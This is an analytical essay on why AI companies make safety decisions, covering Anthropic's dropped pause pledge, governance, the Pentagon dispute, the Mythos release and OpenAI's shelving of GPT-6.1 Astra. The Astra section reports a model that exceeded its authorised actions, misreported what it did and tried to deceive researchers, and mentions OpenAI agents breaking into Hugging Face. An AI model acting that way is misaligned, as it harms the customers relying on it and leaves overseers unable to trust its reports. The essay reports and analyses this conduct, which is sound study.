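Musk has more control over his company than almost any other leader in the table, so a lack of power can't explain why it isn't more careful. He may no longer believe what he said in 2014, or he may think the greatest danger is someone else winning the AI race. Either way, a leader's public alarm is not enough to make a company careful.

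Six companies are too few to settle much. Four of them have leaders who have voiced serious alarm, and these four include the three with the best grades. If alarm and grades were unrelated, this would still happen by chance one time in five (3 of the 15 ways to pick four companies out of six). The top three also have large research staffs and some of the most capable models, so they have more to test and more people to test it. Causation could also run the other way, since a leader who sees worrying results from his own company's tests every month may become more alarmed.

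### Pause pledges from 2023 to 2026

A worried leader might want to make a pause pledge early, because once a dangerous model is finished and a rival is about to release a similar one, everyone in the company will have reasons to go ahead. Having promised to stop makes going ahead more embarrassing.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. The policy allowed an exception, though, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, showed had broadened over time. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do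 so if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

For its last 16 months, the pledge was therefore conditional on what ordinary competitors did. Many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

The policy did have an effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, before it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. That same month, however, the company narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this in its changelog on the grounds that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not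 from an employee stealing the model. This is a reasonable argument, but the standard became easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. It gave several reasons:

- If one careful developer paused and the rest didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
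- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.
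- The political climate had turned against regulation.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

The federal retreat from regulation may have weakened Anthropic's promise for a different reason than the regulatory-threat explanation gives. Anthropic said it had hoped that by the time its models became really dangerous, governments would be ready to coordinate the safeguards no company could manage alone. On this account, it promised less because it had lost hope of regulation. A company may therefore do less when rules fail to arrive, whether it feared them or wanted them for everyone.

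The new policy kept the existing safeguards. It turned the more demanding ones, including strong protection against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It would still delay a model in two situations:

- It has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
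- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

Anthropic's rivals also weakened their safety commitments, some of them before Anthropic did. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements, and that September Google DeepMind began to count competitors' risks in favour of releasing a model. Meta had promised early that year to stop developing any model that it judged a critical risk. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them conditional on what competitors did.

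### What critics and defenders expect next

Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examines, among other things, how far Anthropic had gone back on its word. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Gallagher thinks the people involved weren't negligent and that competition made the outcome predictable. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted it in July 2024, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund a company whose safety commitments limited its returns, so even founders who began with good intentions would end up acting like profit-maximisers.

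Williams and Freund were hostile at first but became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company admitted this than left in place a promise it would break. But they pointed out that Anthropic could have made other promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This is a good objection. The collective-action argument explains why a company won't stop alone, but spending a fixed share of its budget on safety would weaken its position much less than a pause would.

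The competing accounts of the change make different predictions:

| Account | What should happen next |
| --- | --- |
| The leaders mean what they say, and pausing alone would be pointless | The company delays models when it is well ahead, and pushes for strict rules that bind everyone |
| The leaders mean it, but competition decides | Promises give way whenever keeping them would cost the company its position, though it still welcomes rules that bind everyone |
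| Safety was mostly branding | Promises give way, and the company also works to dilute rules that would bind everyone |

A company's attitude to binding law would distinguish the last two accounts, because a law removes the excuse that rivals won't follow. Further weakening of voluntary promises wouldn't distinguish them, since that excuse would still be available.

Anthropic's record on AI legislation is mixed. It supported SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than California passed. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, so that its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.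 Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In November he proposed legislation with mandatory audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

The branding account does not easily explain SB 53, and the most favourable account does not easily explain the compliance document and the draft bill. The middle account fits the evidence best so far, but Anthropic's response if Congress takes up a bill with real speed limits would be much better evidence than an essay supporting them.

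Anthropic may never have to act on its promise to delay when it is ahead, because the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and such evidence is rare in a close race. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met this condition.

### Who can overrule the founders

A founder's beliefs don't help much once the founder has left, changed their mind or lost control. OpenAI and Anthropic both built governance structures to deal with this.

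OpenAI began as a non-profit and later put a commercial company under the non-profit's control. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to overrule him but couldn't keep the company together without him.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On safety questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. These formal powers are substantial, but almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's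 directors would mostly have to overrule decisions they had made themselves.

Anthropic's founders have firmer control. Under Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that issuing new shares can't dilute that vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

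Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at Anthropic's initial valuation. All have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion and the same say over the special share. The pledges reduce how much a founder would personally lose by delaying a product, but each would still have a large financial stake in the company.

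A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. If the company goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are about as risky, the trust and the board must both approve the risk report. A pause pledge used to cover this kind of decision.

It is less clear that the trust would use its position to stop anything. In October 2026 it had four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outsiders can't check all of the trust's powers because the agreement that governs it isn't public,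 as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

The founders' vote weakens one part of Hermle and Leicht's argument, since public shareholders can't replace Anthropic's leaders for being too careful. But Anthropic still has to pay its suppliers, whoever controls the votes. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. It has to keep revenue growing fast to meet those commitments, which the founders took on themselves.

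Founder control also lets founders act on their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs favor safety. Zuckerberg has a controlling vote at Meta and Musk has similar power over xAI, but this has not made either company especially cautious.

### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

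*AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Investors seem not to have minded, since the share sale raised over $81 billion, a record for any company.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge matches Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. The charge about the pause is also true. But the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its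 pledges is unfair, because the company announced the change and explained it at length.

Some of those involved had ties to competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI in 2025, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. Another signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the institute whose index ranks Anthropic first of nine companies. His signature is consistent with that ranking, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe, and Anthropic's best overall grade is a C+.

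Amodei had answered similar criticism in his October reply to Calvin. He admitted some mistakes, said that companies of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost every day, and defended staying at the front as the way to raise standards everywhere. In his November essay he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, whereas his critics want it to stop racing while that question is still open.

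## Decisions on which the motives disagree

A few decisions make it easier to tell the motives apart than most do, because the company gave something up and some of the motives were reasons against doing so. This section examines four, three of them by Anthropic. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, and in April restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. The fourth is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

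The table gives a rough answer to one question about each decision: would a company with only this motive have done it?

| Decision | Regulatory threat | Reputation | Liability | Business customers | Keeping researchers | Leaders' beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | No | Unclear | Probably not | No | Unclear | Yes |
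| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Probably | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |

These judgements were made in hindsight, which tends to make any explanation look better at predicting than it was. The first two decisions are much more useful than the last two for telling the motives apart.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

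Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. These safeguards are for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this. It knew the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers had said that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model Level 3 protections even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready in advance, and it expected to have to fix the first version.

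The safeguards combined classifiers with more than 100 security controls. The classifiers screened conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of dangerous answers. They added a computing cost that Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Under the security controls, two people had to authorise access to the model weights, for example, and a limit on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

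Anthropic kept the cost down by limiting the scope of the safeguards. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and vetted customers could get exemptions. Anthropic applied only its ordinary safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable model in the same system card. It has not published what ASL-3 cost, and nothing suggests that the safeguards delayed the launch.

Fear of regulation is a poor explanation. The House of Representatives passed its ban on state AI laws that same month, so the threat from American legislators was unusually low, though European rules were still coming. Fear of liability explains little more, since nobody had suffered an injury to sue over. Business customers would have liked the security controls, which also protect Anthropic's most valuable property, but customers such as biologists gain nothing when a classifier refuses a harmless question.

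The best sceptical reading is that Anthropic had little choice. Its policy required the stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold and, according to its announcement, for any model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Once the tests on Opus 4 were ambiguous, the company could apply the safeguards, postpone the launch or break a published promise in front of its own staff. A company that cared only about its reputation or keeping its researchers would also have applied the safeguards. The threat of regulation may also have had an indirect effect, because Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when binding federal rules looked likely.

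However, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that month, which suggests it was willing to adjust a promise when keeping it in full was difficult.

Three explanations remain: reputation, researchers, and leaders' beliefs. Anthropic's later conduct slightly favours the last. The company had reserved the right to remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, yet it kept them in February 2026 when it dropped its pause pledge. This evidence is limited because, by then, Anthropic's models were more capable and the need for safeguards was clearer. The launch plans from the spring of 2025 would be better evidence. If they show that Anthropic would have postponed Opus 4 had the classifiers been late, the company was prepared to give up far more than it did.

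### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, began exchanging emails and draft contract language in December. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate military systems. Or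 he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

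The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Her ruling covered only one designation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that they made no legal difference.

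Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

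The threat of regulation explains this decision very poorly, since this government wanted less restraint and had announced the penalty in advance. A company that cared only about avoiding government action would almost certainly have accepted the terms.

The two rulings also give other suppliers different reasons to change their behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court's majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. On that view a supplier can protect itself by dropping its restrictions, whereas on Lin's view keeping quiet about them might have been enough. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

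Anthropic risked a lot of money. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

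In September 2026, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic has a reason to choose a high figure because it is suing, and Lin's March order limited the damage.

Claude also became the top US app within days of the refusal. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers, according to Ramp's figures, though this probably had more to do with the product than with the refusal.

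Anthropic's private conduct suggests that its refusal was not marketing. Michael's memo recommending the designation accused the company of using the negotiations for its "own public relations", and Hegseth called its stance "corporate virtue-signaling". If they were right, we would expect Anthropic to have been tougher in public than in private. But Amodei made the same two objections in his emails, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company seeking publicity would be unlikely to offer that, because it would have ended the dispute quietly.

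The public's reaction was also hard to predict. In October, well after downloads jumped, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the lawsuits ended, Nolan reported.

A more serious rival explanation is that Anthropic refused in order to keep its researchers. The day after the refusal, Amodei wrote a memo to staff dismissing the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater", so he certainly had employees in mind. But staff at OpenAI and Google also urged their leaders to refuse, and both companies signed. Anthropic's employees may care more or have more power, but keeping them would have to be worth a great deal to justify losing billions.

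That leaves the leaders' beliefs as the best explanation, but Anthropic may have expected to lose much less, either because it thought Hegseth was bluffing or because it expected to win in court. Any estimate of the losses that its board saw between February 24 and 26 would show whether it did.

Amodei argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. These beliefs were not mainly about catastrophe, and someone could hold both without worrying about human extinction. The episode is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses for a principle, but weaker evidence about why they test their models for biological weapons risks.

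On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The contract drafts would show how firmly Anthropic held to its principle. The company was giving way if the last draft kept its two restrictions only in name, but if the draft kept both in full, the Pentagon was the one giving way.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

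On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Only selected companies, including Apple, and some government agencies got access. Mythos can find critical flaws in software, and Anthropic restricted access because the model could also exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). This gave those organisations time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

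The company gave up about two months of wider sales of its most capable model. By June it was selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to ordinary customers under stricter safeguards. It also committed what it called substantial resources to securing critical software, at no charge to its national security customers.

Limiting access to Mythos is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, even though it looks like a dramatic sacrifice, because nearly all the motives would lead to it. The victims of a major hack could sue, and journalists would soon find out which model the hackers had used. An attack on a hospital or a bank could also lead to new laws. Many of the potential victims were Anthropic's own customers, who run the software that Mythos could attack. However, customers outside the programme had to wait for a model they might have wanted to buy.

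OpenAI was similarly cautious with a comparable model. In August it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking capabilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 3 it released the model to businesses first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The two companies have different leaders but responded to the same capability in much the same way, so they were probably acting under shared pressures, though OpenAI may also have been copying Anthropic.

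A shortage of computing power, rather than concern for safety, could explain the restriction on Mythos. Large new models take a lot of computing power to run, and if Anthropic was short of it, the company might have had to ration Mythos anyway. In that case, the restriction lost Anthropic almost no sales. Its capacity plans from the spring would show whether it could have served everyone who wanted to buy.

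The choice of partners would also help indicate a company's motive. A company that was merely rationing would favour the customers who paid most, while one worried about attacks would favour the maintainers of the most widely used software, even if they paid nothing.

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also excellent advertising for a company preparing to go public. But OpenAI's finding about its own model five months later makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger. The restriction could have been both necessary and good publicity.

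Anthropic may also have been thinking of the government, which had designated it a security risk a month earlier. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and Amodei discussed the model with White House officials on April 17. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using it around then. On June 2, a White House order set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models.

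If Anthropic restricted Mythos to repair relations with Washington, it only partly succeeded, since the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model in September. Knowing when Anthropic decided on the restriction would help identify its motive, because a decision made before the dispute could hardly have been a response to it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised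 to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions properly. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI still had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two more GPT-6 models the week before it announced the cancellation, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The company lost whatever it had spent on finishing GPT-6.1 and went without a better flagship for a matter of weeks.

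Commercial motives easily explain this decision. A business that puts an AI agent in charge of its accounts doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false report. Any software company might cancel an update that was worse than the current version in ways its customers would notice.

Reputation, liability and the threat of regulation are also consistent with the cancellation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the company signed the Joint Commitment at the White House the day after confirming the cancellation. If a model had caused damage after failing OpenAI's own tests, the victims' lawyers could have used the test results against the company.

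The wish to retain researchers explains this less well, because it emerged within days that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers.

A comparison with GPT-6 Astra gives some support to the customer explanation. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released that model even though it was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Much of that danger falls on people who are not OpenAI's customers, whereas customers would have been the first to suffer from the cancelled model's failure to follow instructions.

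A more charitable explanation, though, is that a company can put monitoring and access controls around a dangerous skill, while it is much harder to build safeguards around a model that misreports what it has done. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its monitoring and access controls for GPT-6 Astra. Its pause in August is also evidence of caution, since it came days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures made slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

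This decision is consistent with all of the explanations, so it is the least useful for telling them apart. OpenAI's sales forecasts for GPT-6.1 would show whether the company had cancelled a valuable product or a disappointing one. It would also help to know whether GPT-6.2 passed the same two evaluations, or whether OpenAI changed the evaluations or the pass mark. A company that shelves a model while its current one is selling well may behave differently when a rival is ahead.

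### Decisions that nobody reported

All four decisions were choices to hold back, and all four made headlines. This selection makes the explanation based on leaders' beliefs look stronger than it is, because a fear of catastrophe predicts caution and so fits almost any list of cautious acts. A fair test would also include times when companies went ahead despite a warning, such as when Anthropic insisted in August that it didn't need to slow down and when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card.

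The distortion could be large. Suppose a company faces 50 decisions in which caution has a downside for it, and chooses caution in five. If it announces all five, and leaks reveal five of the other 45, outsiders will think it is cautious half the time, though the true figure is 10%.

Outsiders can also underestimate how seriously a company takes the danger. If it abandoned a risky training run and told nobody, that would be some of the best evidence that its leaders believe in the danger, but outsiders wouldn't know about it.

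The Pentagon dispute is the best documented of the four cases because it went to court, which is probably part of why it also distinguishes best between the motives. For the other three, outsiders rely mostly on what the companies and their staff have said.

A complete list of release decisions would be better still, if it included the cases where safety staff asked for a delay and didn't get one, and what each delay would have cost. The auditors the companies agreed to hire under the Joint Commitment could compile this list, but the companies' boards wouldn't have to publish it.
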